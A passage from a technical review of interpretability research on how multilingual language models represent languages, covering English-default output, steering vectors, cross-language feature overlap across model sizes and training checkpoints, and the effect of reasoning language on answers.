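|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The late stage is the hardest to measure. In Gemma, patching changed the language in at most 12% of outputs for Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian. These rates may be low because the researchers altered only one vector, and only while the model generated its first token, so the original language label in the prompt could still affect later tokens.

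Qian and Scherrer call the early stage an English default, but the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the signal might reflect that request. Other target languages mostly took effect later, around layers 22–24, which supports the English-default reading. Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to prompts for translating English into Nynorsk. English grammatical words reached a combined probability of 47% at layer 22 before falling to 3% near the end. Hypothesis A predicts such words, but they could also come from the English sentence in the prompt.

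In Gemma, swapping sparse autoencoder features failed to reproduce the early switch in output language. Copying whole states at the layer where the switch occurs produced English in 76–97% of outputs, while adding or removing three to seven selected features per layer produced it in 0–5%. Feature swaps had changed the output language in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the two experiments used different models, dictionaries and layers, so they don't directly conflict. Still, a group of features that responds to a language may not be enough to control whether the model outputs it.

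*Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that models recall facts through an English-centric process and convert the answer into the target language in late layers. Fierro and colleagues found that the output language is determined before the answer, but they always copied states from English prompts, so they measured when an English signal takes effect. Qian and Scherrer report that English signals take effect earlier than those for most other languages, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two findings.

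The same caution applies to the "limone" result. Qian and Scherrer say the early signal favours English and other widely used Latin-script languages, which probably include Italian. Copying a state from the French–Chinese prompt into the German–Italian one would show whether Chinese also takes effect before the concept.

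## What advantages does English keep inside multilingual models?

A model can represent many languages in a shared concept space and still favor English. English may lie closer to the shared concepts, the model may read English more accurately, or it may default to English when it puts a concept into words. Schut and colleagues make the strongest case for the first possibility, concluding that models choose the main words of a French or Mandarin sentence in a space closest to English. Their evidence comes from open-ended text, which the single-word experiments don't cover.

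### English words behind French and Mandarin sentences

The study uses 72 target words, from "animal" to "thermodynamics". For each word, GPT-4o wrote ten sentence openings in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected them. The opening "She took a", for example, can continue with "bus" or "walk". Four models then generated 720 sentences each.

Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens to each model as it wrote and listed the English words decoded from its layers. For every word in the finished sentence, GPT-4o picked the closest word on the list and rated the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). A word with a rating of 4 or 5 counted as having passed through English. Matching the Dutch "vaas" (vase) with "vessel" would get only a 3.

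| Model | Official languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

Some of these matches are not evidence of English, because a word like "water" is spelled the same in Dutch and the lens would print it either way. Schut and colleagues mark how much of each result such homographs could explain. In their word list, 14 Dutch words and 15 French ones share the English spelling. They count none for German, presumably because German capitalizes its nouns, although "Bus", "Film" and "Taxi" differ from the English words only in capitalization. Mandarin is the clearest case because it has no homographs with English, and its share is still between 41% and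 71%.

Chance matches are harder to rule out, because every layer adds a candidate to the list and GPT-4o looks for the best one. The researchers checked 100 ratings by hand, but they give no baseline for how often a word would match a list taken from an unrelated sentence. The absolute percentages are therefore less reliable than the differences between models. The number of candidates alone doesn't explain those differences, since Llama has the most layers of the four models but the second-lowest average.

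Schut and colleagues suggest that models rely less on English when they are larger or trained on more languages. The number of languages fits the order of the models' average shares passing through English, but size fits it poorly, since Aya is much smaller than Llama and has the lowest average. Within a model, official support for a language doesn't predict its share either. Of the four languages studied, Dutch has the highest share in Aya, where it is one of 23 supported languages, and the lowest in Llama, which doesn't officially support it.

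The lens often showed English words for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it rarely did so for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions. For example, Llama continued "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" (the boat sailed smoothly on the) with "eau au calme du lac". The lens showed English words for "eau" (water) and "lac" (lake), but not for "du" (of the). Hypothesis A, under which the model works on English words, predicts English for the grammatical words too, so these two models better fit hypothesis C, under which a shared concept space lies closer to English.

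The averages suggest that Gemma and Mixtral behave differently. If half the words in a sentence are grammatical and all the rest pass through English, Gemma's average of 70% requires 40% of the grammatical words to pass through English too, compared with 10% for Llama and none for Aya. An English pivot is therefore harder to dismiss for Gemma. Qian and Scherrer also found English grammatical words in the middle layers of a smaller Gemma model, though their prompts contained an English sentence.

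### English vectors for French sentences

Schut and colleagues tested whether the models use this English content by adding two steering vectors at once, one for a topic and one for the output language. The topic vector for "animal" is the difference between the hidden states for sentences about animals and those for other sentences, all in one language. They counted steering as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and didn't collapse into stuttering.

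Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. For example, they worked better than vectors computed from French sentences for producing a French sentence about animals. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal concept space. In such a space, they argue, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

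That conclusion depends on the model extracting the concept equally well from every language. Suppose instead that the topic vector from language $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = c + \varepsilon_\ell$$

where $c$ is the concept, identical in all languages, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is an error. The error could come from a misread sentence, or from something irrelevant that the ten example sentences have in common. Adding $\gamma v_\ell$ to a hidden state gives the same useful push, $\gamma c$, whatever the language. It also adds $\gamma \varepsilon_\ell$, which pushes the model toward something unintended and could make the text incoherent. If English sentences produce smaller errors, English vectors will work best even in a perfectly neutral space.

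The measured similarity between topic vectors is compatible with this explanation. For two languages $a$ and $b$ whose errors are at right angles to the concept and to each other, the cosine between the vectors is

$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + e_a^2)(1 + e_b^2)}}$$

where $e$ is the length of the error relative to the concept. Errors half as long as the concept give a cosine of 0.8, which is about what Schut and colleagues found between languages.

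We might also expect smaller errors in English because its words are split into fewer tokens, so the model has less work to do to assemble their meaning. Llama's tokenizer splits the English words on the list into 1.39 tokens on average, compared with 1.80 for Mandarin and between 2.03 and 2.12 for the other languages. In Mixtral, the English words average 1.31 tokens and the Mandarin words 3.52. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Smaller errors could explain this, but so could a concept space close to English.

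Random error can't be the whole explanation. Adding a language vector made the topic vectors from different languages more similar, so part of the difference between them is systematic. Computing each vector from more sentences would directly test whether the rest is random. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so going from ten to forty would halve it, and any advantage it causes would shrink too. If the model consistently misreads a particular Dutch word, more sentences wouldn't remove that error, but averaging vectors over several languages, as Dumas and colleagues did with hidden states, should remove much of it.

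Without those tests, the steering results show that English is a better source of topic vectors, but not whether this is because of the shared space itself or how accurately the model maps each language into it.

### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates two claims that the label "English-centric" often combines. The term "semantic hub" comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region, the hub, integrates meaning from regions that each handle one sense. In a language model, the hub would be a shared space in the middle layers.

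Take the Chinese text "这篇论文太难" ("this paper is so hard to"), which could continue with 写 ("write"). The first claim is that its hidden state $h_{\text{zh}}$ lies closer to that of its English translation, $h_{\text{en}}$, than to that of an unrelated English sentence, $h'_{\text{en}}$:

$$\text{sim}(h_{\text{zh}}, h_{\text{en}}) > \text{sim}(h_{\text{zh}}, h'_{\text{en}})$$

The second is that words of the model's dominant language anchor this space, so the logit lens gives the English continuation a higher probability than the Chinese one:

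$$P(\text{write} \mid h_{\text{zh}}) > P(\text{写} \mid h_{\text{zh}})$$

Wu and colleagues tested the first claim on 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In all four models, translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. For the second claim, they gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. From layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word. This extends the earlier Llama-2 result from artificial word lists to ordinary text.

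BLOOM, whose training text has a more even mix of languages, also brought translations together, but no language clearly dominated its middle layers. The tokens closest to its hidden states were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. A model can therefore bring translations together without anchoring them in English words, and Llama's English anchor is an addition to the shared space rather than a requirement for it.

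Wu and colleagues also steered Llama-3 toward positive or negative sentiment. They made each steering vector by subtracting the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good", or by using the equivalent pair in Spanish ("Bueno" and "Malo") or Chinese (好 and 坏). They then added the vector while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. English vectors worked about as well as those from the text's own language. Schut and colleagues found a clearer advantage for English, but they also required a specific word to appear. An error in the vector may matter more when the sentence must contain a particular word, such as "bouquet", than when it only needs to have the right sentiment.

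The side effects give some support to the noise explanation. In one of the two directions, Spanish vectors lowered the relevance of the Spanish text to its opening from 0.861 to 0.842, while English vectors lowered it only to 0.857, with a standard deviation of at most 0.004 across ten runs. Less accurate Spanish vectors could explain this difference. For Chinese text, however, the two sources differed by only 0.001 or 0.002, so English vectors are not always less noisy.

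### English as the default output

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym circuit, the shared features for "large" favour English words through their direct connections. Output in French or Chinese depends more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

English also benefits indirectly. The features that respond to an opening quotation mark in English text promote "large" mainly by weakening other features that suppress the English word and promote its equivalents in other languages. One of these other features promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses them in other languages, especially English. When an English prompt weakens these features, the shared features produce an English word on their own.

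This wiring could also explain what the logit lens shows. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and adds the direction $d_i$ to the hidden state, the lens gives token $t$ a score of

$$z_t = u_t \cdot h = \sum_i a_i\,(u_t \cdot d_i)$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding. The formula leaves out the rescaling of the hidden state and the part that the features don't capture. Each term is the direct connection from one feature to one word. The lens therefore adds up the very connections that favour English and misses any that work through later layers.

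Suppose the shared features for "large" give "big" a score of 2 and "grand" a score of 1. In a middle layer, the lens shows "big" with 73% of the probability between the two. Later, the French features add 2 to the score for "grand", raising it to 3 and giving it 73% instead. The concept stays the same throughout, and only the last step favours a language. The lens would still show English first and then French, although the model never computed an English answer and translated it.

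The same account fits the pattern in Schut and colleagues' sentences. "Eau" expresses a concept that has an English name, while "du" depends on French grammar and the gender of the next noun. Shared features therefore can't determine "du", and the model may choose it only once French features are active.

Anthropic's evidence concerns one kind of prompt in one model, but Schut and colleagues found a similar default with a different method. They took the hidden states for the same question in two languages, such as "The capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch, and blended them:

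$$\alpha\, h_{\text{nl}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{en}}$$

If the model stores the answer separately from the language, blending should preserve the answer, as with the averages that Dumas and colleagues patched in. The results were broadly consistent with this. Accuracy on the blended states generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, and blending mainly changed the language of the answer. All four models were most likely to answer in English. Mixtral was about equally likely to answer in French and German and least likely to answer in Dutch, so the default is better described as a ranking of languages than as English against all others.

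### Right answers in the wrong language

A model with an English default should sometimes find the right answer and then give it in English by mistake. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, distinguish this from the opposite failure, in which the model uses the right language but gets a question wrong that it could probably answer in English. They tested Qwen-3-32B on three tasks, first with the whole prompt in one language and then with English instructions around a question in another:

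| Task | Prompt | Score for correct answers | Answers in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: multiple-choice knowledge questions | One language | 51.8 | 45.2% |
| MMLU | English instructions | 60.5 | 8.4% |
| MGSM: school mathematics | One language | 66.6 | 65.6% |
| MGSM | English instructions | 57.0 | 6.8% |
| XQuAD: questions about a passage | One language | 55.5 | 81.1% |
| XQuAD | English instructions | 52.7 | 11.0% |

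Replying in English to English instructions isn't clearly a mistake. The rows for prompts written in a single language are better evidence of a default to English. In those rows, fewer than half of the answers to the knowledge questions were in the language of the prompt.

On MMLU, English instructions raised the score by almost nine points, although the questions stayed in the other language. The model must therefore have understood more of the questions, and known more of the answers, than its score when everything was in that language suggested. The instructions could have held it back, or it could have had trouble reasoning and answering in that language. But English instructions lowered the mathematics scores by almost ten points, so they do not help on every task.

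Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the final layers of Qwen and BLOOM, about 3–5% of the parameters. Afterward, more than 98% of the answers were in the intended language, and accuracy didn't drop. Retraining the whole model gave nearly the same result. This fits the view that late layers choose the output language, but it doesn't prove that the fault began there, because late layers can learn to correct a faulty signal from earlier ones.

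### Gaps that remain when the answer is a number

In mathematics, wording can't explain a gap between languages, because the answer has the same digits in every language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues relied on this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026), a study of how much models work out before they write it down. They gave three models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and made each model reason in the language of the problem. They then cut off the written reasoning after 10% of its sentences, 20% and so on, and made the model answer immediately.

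An early correct answer doesn't count as hidden reasoning if the model has already written it in the visible part. Liu and colleagues therefore combine two quantities into a score:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\, dr$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of the reasoning that remains, $a(r)$ is the accuracy at that point, and $g(r)$ is the share of correct answers that already appear in the text. If the model gets 60% right at the halfway mark and has already written a fifth of those answers, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

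| Language | Average accuracy over all cuts, 32B model | Hidden reasoning score, 32B model | Hidden reasoning score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

In the larger model, English has almost no lead over Spanish or German in hidden reasoning. All three are far ahead of Telugu and Swahili, for which models have much less training text. The advantage of English is therefore partly one that any language with plenty of training data would have.

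In several well-resourced languages, the model answered about a fifth of the problems correctly without writing any reasoning. Some of these answers were memorized. When Liu and colleagues changed one number in such problems, the 32B model still gave the old answer to 32% of them in English and 37% in Swahili. These figures are upper limits on memorization, because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Since the rates are similar, memorization is unlikely to explain English's lead over Swahili.

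To find where Swahili falls behind, the researchers next used the logit lens to follow the correct number through the layers. The number is the same token in every language, so the lens can't favour an English word here. It rose through the ranking in much the same way in all 11 languages, which suggests that the models use similar steps for each.

Hidden states were less alike across languages. The states for German, Russian and Chinese problems were fairly similar to those for the same problems in English, while the states for Swahili problems were less similar, whether or not the model solved them. For Thai, the similarity was higher when the model solved the problem. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a reasoning path centred on English, which the model also uses for other languages if it has enough data in them.

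The same pattern would appear if the model failed to understand the problem. If it misunderstands a Swahili sentence, its later layers start from the wrong quantities and can't reach the region where they would solve the problem. This explanation fits the Thai results well, because the model's states are closer to English when it gets the answer right. It requires a region shared across languages, but that region doesn't have to be centred on English.

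Liu and colleagues use a weak comparison to show an English centre. They compare German's similarity to English with its average similarity to the nine other languages, which include Swahili and Telugu. If the model reads those two badly, they would lower the average, and English would stand out even if the space had no English centre. It would be fairer to compare German's similarity to English directly with its similarity to French.

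### Facts in several languages

Failures to recall a fact may arise elsewhere, though there is less evidence for this. Schut and colleagues used causal tracing on questions about capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. After they added noise to the country's name, restoring a clean hidden state recovered the answer in two places: at the name in the middle layers, and at a later stage where the model probably retrieves the capital. Both places were in similar layers across the four languages.

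This would be hard to explain if each language had its own store of facts in a different part of the model. But the method only works on prompts that the model answers correctly without noise, so it covers successful recall and leaves out the facts that a model knows only in English, which are the ones that need explaining.

Other work suggests that the later steps of recall differ between languages. According to Schut and colleagues, Fierro and colleagues found that models gather information about the subject in the same way across languages, but that how they extract the requested answer depends on the language. *Paths Not Taken* proposes that recall is English-centric, which would require a final conversion from English into the target language, where a correct answer could get lost. Models could also fail at the reading step, for example by not recognizing a person whose name appears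 in an unfamiliar script.

Better experiments could separate these stages. Asking for a year instead of a name would remove differences in wording, since the digits stay the same. Patching the subject's hidden state from an English prompt into a Swahili one would bypass the step where the model reads the name. If the model then produced the right year after failing on the original Swahili prompt, it had stored the fact but failed to recognize the subject.

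### Reasoning written in another language

On harder problems, models do most of their reasoning in writing. When Liu and colleagues used translated competition problems, the hidden reasoning score fell to 0.06 or less in every language, and English regained a clear lead. The 32B model's average accuracy over all cuts was 0.18 in English, 0.13 in Chinese and 0.06 in German. English and German had been nearly equal in hidden reasoning on the school problems, so part of this lead may come from how well the model reasons in writing.

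That comparison changes the language of both the problem and the reasoning. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* changes only the language of the reasoning. The question and the final answer are always in English, and the model writes its reasoning in one of 15 languages. If the model turned everything it wrote back into the same English-based computation, the choice of language should hardly affect the answers.

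The language a model reasons in affects how varied its answers are. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* tested this with 100 open-ended questions and 15 answers to each, using a separate model to judge which answers were really different. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, about 4.3 of the 15 were distinct, compared with 5.5 in Swedish and 6.2 in Hebrew. Reasoning in Chinese gave almost the same result as English. Across four models, answers varied more when the hidden states for a reasoning language lay farther from those for English, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88.

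The hidden states for different reasoning languages occupied separate regions at every layer examined, including the middle ones. Like Martins and Dunn's language averages, this result doesn't rule out shared concepts, because the researchers averaged the states over all tokens and questions, which cancels out the content.

Greater variety could also be noise. Models are trained on less Hebrew than English, so their reasoning in Hebrew may vary more at random, and the English answers would then do the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B shows signs of this. When it reasoned in Hebrew, its answers became more varied and its quality rating dropped from 95.8 to 89.2. But in Qwen3-8B, reasoning in Swedish increased variety with no loss of quality. Reasoning in Chinese, which is unrelated to English, had little effect on variety, whereas Norwegian, a close relative of English, raised the number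 of distinct answers to about 6. That suggests the amount of training text in a language matters more than how different the language is from English.

Reasoning in several languages also spread the answers more widely on questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. On a scale where 100 is an even spread over the options, Qwen3-8B scored 40 when reasoning in English and 59 when reasoning in a mixture of 15 languages. Translating the questions into those languages instead gave 52. A wider spread doesn't necessarily reflect the world's opinions more accurately, since random answers would score highest. Researchers could test whether reasoning in Norwegian moves the answers toward those Norwegians give, which would show whether the language contributes its own content or only weakens the influence of English.

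## Does the share of language-independent features grow with scale?

Anthropic says the share grows with scale. In its March 2025 comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. If larger models generally share more, experiments on small open models could understate how much of a large model's processing is language-independent. But the claim is based on only two models, and open models of several sizes don't show a steady increase. The evidence that sharing grows during training is more consistent.

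### Features active in a paragraph and its translation

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of subjects into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they then calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of features, which they call "intersection over union".

Suppose that in one layer an English paragraph activates 100 features and its French translation activates 90, with 60 active in both. The number active in at least one is 100 + 90 − 60 = 130, so the overlap is 60/130, or 46%. An unrelated French paragraph that also activates 90 features might share 20 of them with the English one, an overlap of 20/170, or 12%. Lindsey and colleagues used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline because some features, such as those for commas, are active in almost any text.

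Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Those two pairs are more informative than English–French because English and French share an alphabet and many words, so a feature that responds to the spelling of "nation" could be active in both without representing any meaning. Comparisons with Chinese exclude most such features, but not all, since a translation usually keeps the digits of a date. The baseline doesn't remove features that respond to those digits, because an unrelated paragraph contains different dates.

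### What the ratio can hide

The ratio can be low even when two texts share many features. If an English text activates 100 features and its Chinese translation activates the same 100 plus 100 others, the overlap is 50%. Dividing the number of shared features by the size of the smaller set instead would give 100%.

This matters when comparing model sizes because a weaker model may activate more irrelevant features on Chinese text. In the earlier example, 40 stray features in the translation would lower the overlap from 46% (60/130) to 35% (60/170), even though the same 60 features were still shared. A tokenizer that splits Chinese into many pieces could have the same effect, since more features may activate at least once when the paragraph has more tokens.

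"Twice the proportion" is also harder to interpret than it sounds. If two texts activate equally many features and share a fraction $s$ of them, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{2 - s}$$

If overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either text, and both texts have the same number of active features, an overlap of 20% means that each text shares a third of its features with the other. An overlap of 40% means that it shares 57%, so doubling the overlap increases the shared fraction by a factor of only about 1.7. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't say whether "more than twice" is before or after subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts. If the smaller model scored 23% on translations and 3% on unrelated text, and the larger one 46% and 26%, the overlap on translations would double while the part due to shared content stayed at 20 points.

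Even a correct count of shared features is weak evidence of what they do. Le (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, searched Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 for features that start a translation, varying the languages of the prompt, the source text and the output. In each model, more than 20 features were frequently active in every setting, but nearly all had small or inconsistent effects when Le amplified or removed them. Only one feature per model reliably made translations better when amplified and worse when removed, across 23 language settings. Anthropic's announcement describes shared "circuitry", but the overlap experiment counts active features, many of which may have no influence on the output.

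### Differences other than size

Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the smaller model. It may be the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues describe alongside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Whether or not it is, their account of the two models shows how much can differ besides size:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Pretraining only | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
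| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens used to train that dictionary | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Text used to train the dictionary | Pretraining data | Pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Penalty on feature activity | The same for every dictionary size | Higher for larger dictionaries |

A dictionary trained on more text has more examples from which to learn a single feature for the English and Chinese words for "flower". It could therefore show more sharing, particularly for Chinese, even if the model represents flowers the same way. But a larger dictionary can split one shared feature into an English version and a Chinese version, which lowers the overlap. Differences between dictionaries could thus exaggerate or conceal the effect of model size.

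Dictionary quality varies widely between models. Qian and Scherrer found that the dictionaries could reproduce 90–96% of the hidden state at the last token for Gemma, 45–73% for Qwen and 26–55% for Llama. With the Llama dictionary, they could not identify any feature exclusive to one language, and they left out two of their feature-level tests for that model. Their patching experiments, which need no dictionary, gave similar results for all three models, whereas feature counts alone would have suggested that Llama works differently.

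The training mix could also explain part of the gap. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that overlap with English features rose from about 77% to 84% as the English share of the training text increased from 20% to 90%.

The smaller model may simply understand Chinese less well. That is a flaw in the comparison if the question is whether additional parameters cause sharing, because the effect of parameter count then has to be separated from the effect of better Chinese. If the question is only what to expect inside a larger model, better Chinese can be treated as part of the effect of size.

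The machine translations are probably a smaller problem. Karne also used a Claude model, though a much newer one, to paraphrase sentences and translate the paraphrases. Native speakers checked them and corrected 9% of the Russian paraphrases and 29% of the Serbian ones, mostly by changing a few words. The main results showed no robust difference between corrected and uncorrected sentences. The choice of languages is a more serious limit, because English, French and Chinese all have abundant training text. The experiment therefore can't show whether a larger model also shares more features with a language that has less training text, such as Swahili.

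### Open models of several sizes

Karne's study is the closest open counterpart to Anthropic's. It computes the same ratio for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using dictionaries with 16,384 features per layer. It uses only the last token of each sentence, where about 10–20 features are active, so the two sets being compared can't differ in size as much as they can over a whole paragraph. Karne reports that the effects of script, language, wording and meaning follow a pattern that holds in all three models, but does not describe a trend with size.

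Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts*, the 30-sentence study of Serbian, did find that the feature overlap between the two alphabets rose with the size of the Gemma 3 model. The study compares scripts within a single language, so it supports only part of Anthropic's claim. Using dictionaries of equal size doesn't fully solve the problem either. A model with 27 billion parameters probably represents more than one with a billion, so 16,384 features would cover a smaller part of what it represents.

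Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, avoid dictionaries altogether. They study attention heads, the units within a layer's attention part that each move information between positions separately. In Spanish, "yo" (I) takes "como" (eat) and "tú" (you) takes "comes". The researchers ran a model on a prompt with one pronoun, copied the output of a single head into a run with the other pronoun, and measured how far the preferred verb ending shifted:

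$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}} - \Delta_{\text{corr}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corr}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score of the ending that fits the first pronoun minus the score of the other ending. Its value is $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ in the first run, $\Delta_{\text{corr}}$ in the second, and $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ in the second run after the copy. If these are 4, −2 and 1, the head restores 3/6, or half, of the difference. Repeating this for every head gives a map of where the model handles verb agreement. The researchers then correlated the maps for different languages. In their main set of six models, the average correlation between languages that conjugate their verbs was 0.59.

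They then used a smaller set of languages to compare sizes within three model families: five sizes of BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three of Qwen2 and two of Gemma 2. The maps became more alike as the models grew in some families, but in others their similarity levelled off or hardly changed. Accuracy didn't explain these differences, since models that conjugated equally well could still differ in how similar their maps were. Fine-tuning on instructions had no consistent effect, which suggests that the fine-tuning of Claude 3.5 Haiku may matter less than its other differences from the smaller model.

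Gidi and colleagues tested only one grammatical task, verb agreement, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Larger models could share more meanings across languages even if they don't share more of the features for verb agreement. The BLOOM, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models they tested are all fairly small by current standards, so a trend that appears only in much larger models would not show up in their results.

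### Sharing that develops during training

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked individual neurons through the training of BLOOM-560M. For each of 200 word meanings, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they collected sentences that contained it and sentences that did not, then machine-translated both sets into other languages. In each language, they ranked the neurons by how well their activation separated the two sets and kept the top 500 for each meaning.

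At first, different languages relied largely on different neurons. By the end of training, each language's set of 500 neurons shared an average of 83, about a sixth, with another language's set. The model has roughly 100,000 neurons of this kind, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. The researchers divided the overlap by 500, whereas Anthropic's measure divides by the number of features in at least one of the two sets. That would make the same overlap 83/917, or 9%, so the two studies' figures can't be compared directly.

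Most of the increase came before training step 100,000, and checkpoints from then until step 400,000 were almost indistinguishable. The shared neurons were concentrated in the middle layers. Over the same period, the language of the text became harder to identify from some layers. At step 1,000, a simple classifier could identify it well from any layer, but by step 400,000 its accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57%.

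The researchers also tested what the neurons do by having the model write without a prompt while they held the 500 neurons for a meaning such as "earthquake", identified from Spanish sentences, at their typical activation for that meaning. At step 10,000, the model wrote mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it wrote about earthquakes, mostly in English. Apparently the neurons still determined the subject but no longer the language, so the model defaulted to English, the most common language in its training text. Neurons identified from Swahili sentences didn't produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show the same change for Swahili.

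Verb agreement followed a similar course. Gidi and colleagues examined BLOOM-1.7B at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 300,000 and found that the maps for different languages tended to become more alike. Similarity rose sharply and then levelled off for some language pairs, and rose gradually for others. The checkpoint comparisons in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* measured which language dominates rather than how much the languages share.

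Sharing may remain incomplete, however. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared BLOOM after 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens using a crosscoder, a feature dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. Using one dictionary avoids differences that could arise from training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint. For each language, the researchers took the ten features that most affected verb agreement. Hindi had fewer of these in common with the other languages, and most of those it did share detected punctuation or parentheses. The researchers suggest that Hindi and Arabic may keep language-specific features for agreement in the middle layer they studied.

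### More training or more parameters

Larger models usually train on more text, so the effect of more training can look like an effect of size. The Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, illustrate this problem. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared them using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two models arrange the same sentences in the same pattern. For example, sentences that are close together in the English model would have translations that are close together in the French model.

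| Training text per model | Parameters | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 39 million | |
| 10 MB | 39 million | Text |
| 100 MB | 125 million | Text and size |
| 1,000 MB | 125 million | Text |

The score rose at every step. The second and fourth rows show that more text makes models of the same size more alike. The third row doesn't isolate the effect of size, and Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that CKA can rise just because models are wider or deeper. Model quality matters too. Among same-size models trained on 1,000 MB, pairs that predicted text better were also more alike, with a correlation of −0.43 between prediction error and CKA. These comparisons are between separate models, not between languages within one model, but the effects of text, quality and size could also be confounded in Anthropic's comparison.

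Riemenschneider and Frank propose that a model has too little capacity to store "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately, so training compresses them into one representation. If so, a larger model trained on the same text should be under less pressure to share, yet Anthropic reports more sharing in the larger model. The two may still be compatible. Sharing is useful even when capacity isn't limited, because what a model learns about houses from English text can improve its predictions in Spanish. A larger model might be better at finding such connections.

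Riemenschneider and Frank saw the same trends during training in BLOOM-7B1, which has more than 12 times as many parameters as BLOOM-560M. This doesn't settle whether the larger model shares more across languages, because they used half as many word meanings for it and 500 neurons are a much smaller fraction of its total.

### A controlled test of size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need at least four or five models that differ only in their number of parameters. They would have to train all of them on the same text in the same order, and ideally train several of each size from different random starting values to show how much the overlap between languages varies by chance. The models would also need the same tokenizer, because in *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), English and German representations aligned at earlier layers when the tokenizer was built for fewer languages.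 Alignment reached a high threshold at layer 13 with a tokenizer for 419 languages but at layer 10 with one for two languages, although both had vocabularies of 64,000 tokens.

The dictionaries would need to reproduce each model's activations equally well in every language, which may require larger dictionaries for larger models. Repeating the count with several dictionary sizes would show whether the result depends on dictionary size. The texts should be human translations into languages with both large and small amounts of training data. Researchers could report the usual ratio along with the baseline, the number of active features in each text, and the overlap relative to the smaller set. They could also swap features between languages in each model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "small" and "hot", to check whether the shared features affect the answer.

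BLOOM would be a practical place to start, because it comes in several sizes with public checkpoints, though Riemenschneider and Frank had to discard a few that seemed to be corrupted. Researchers could use the checkpoints to compare models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens, and then models of different sizes that predict each language equally well. If overlap grows with size only in the first comparison, larger models share more features across languages because they learn the languages faster or better. If it also grows in the second, the additional parameters themselves increase sharing.

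## Does a shared representation depend on English-heavy training data?

Results from small models suggest that a shared representation doesn't depend on English-heavy training data. A network trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, develops multilingual features in its middle layers much as English-heavy networks do. Even models each trained on a single language arrange their representations of sentences in similar patterns. The mix of training languages seems to have more effect on which language the middle layers resemble and how well the model performs in each language.

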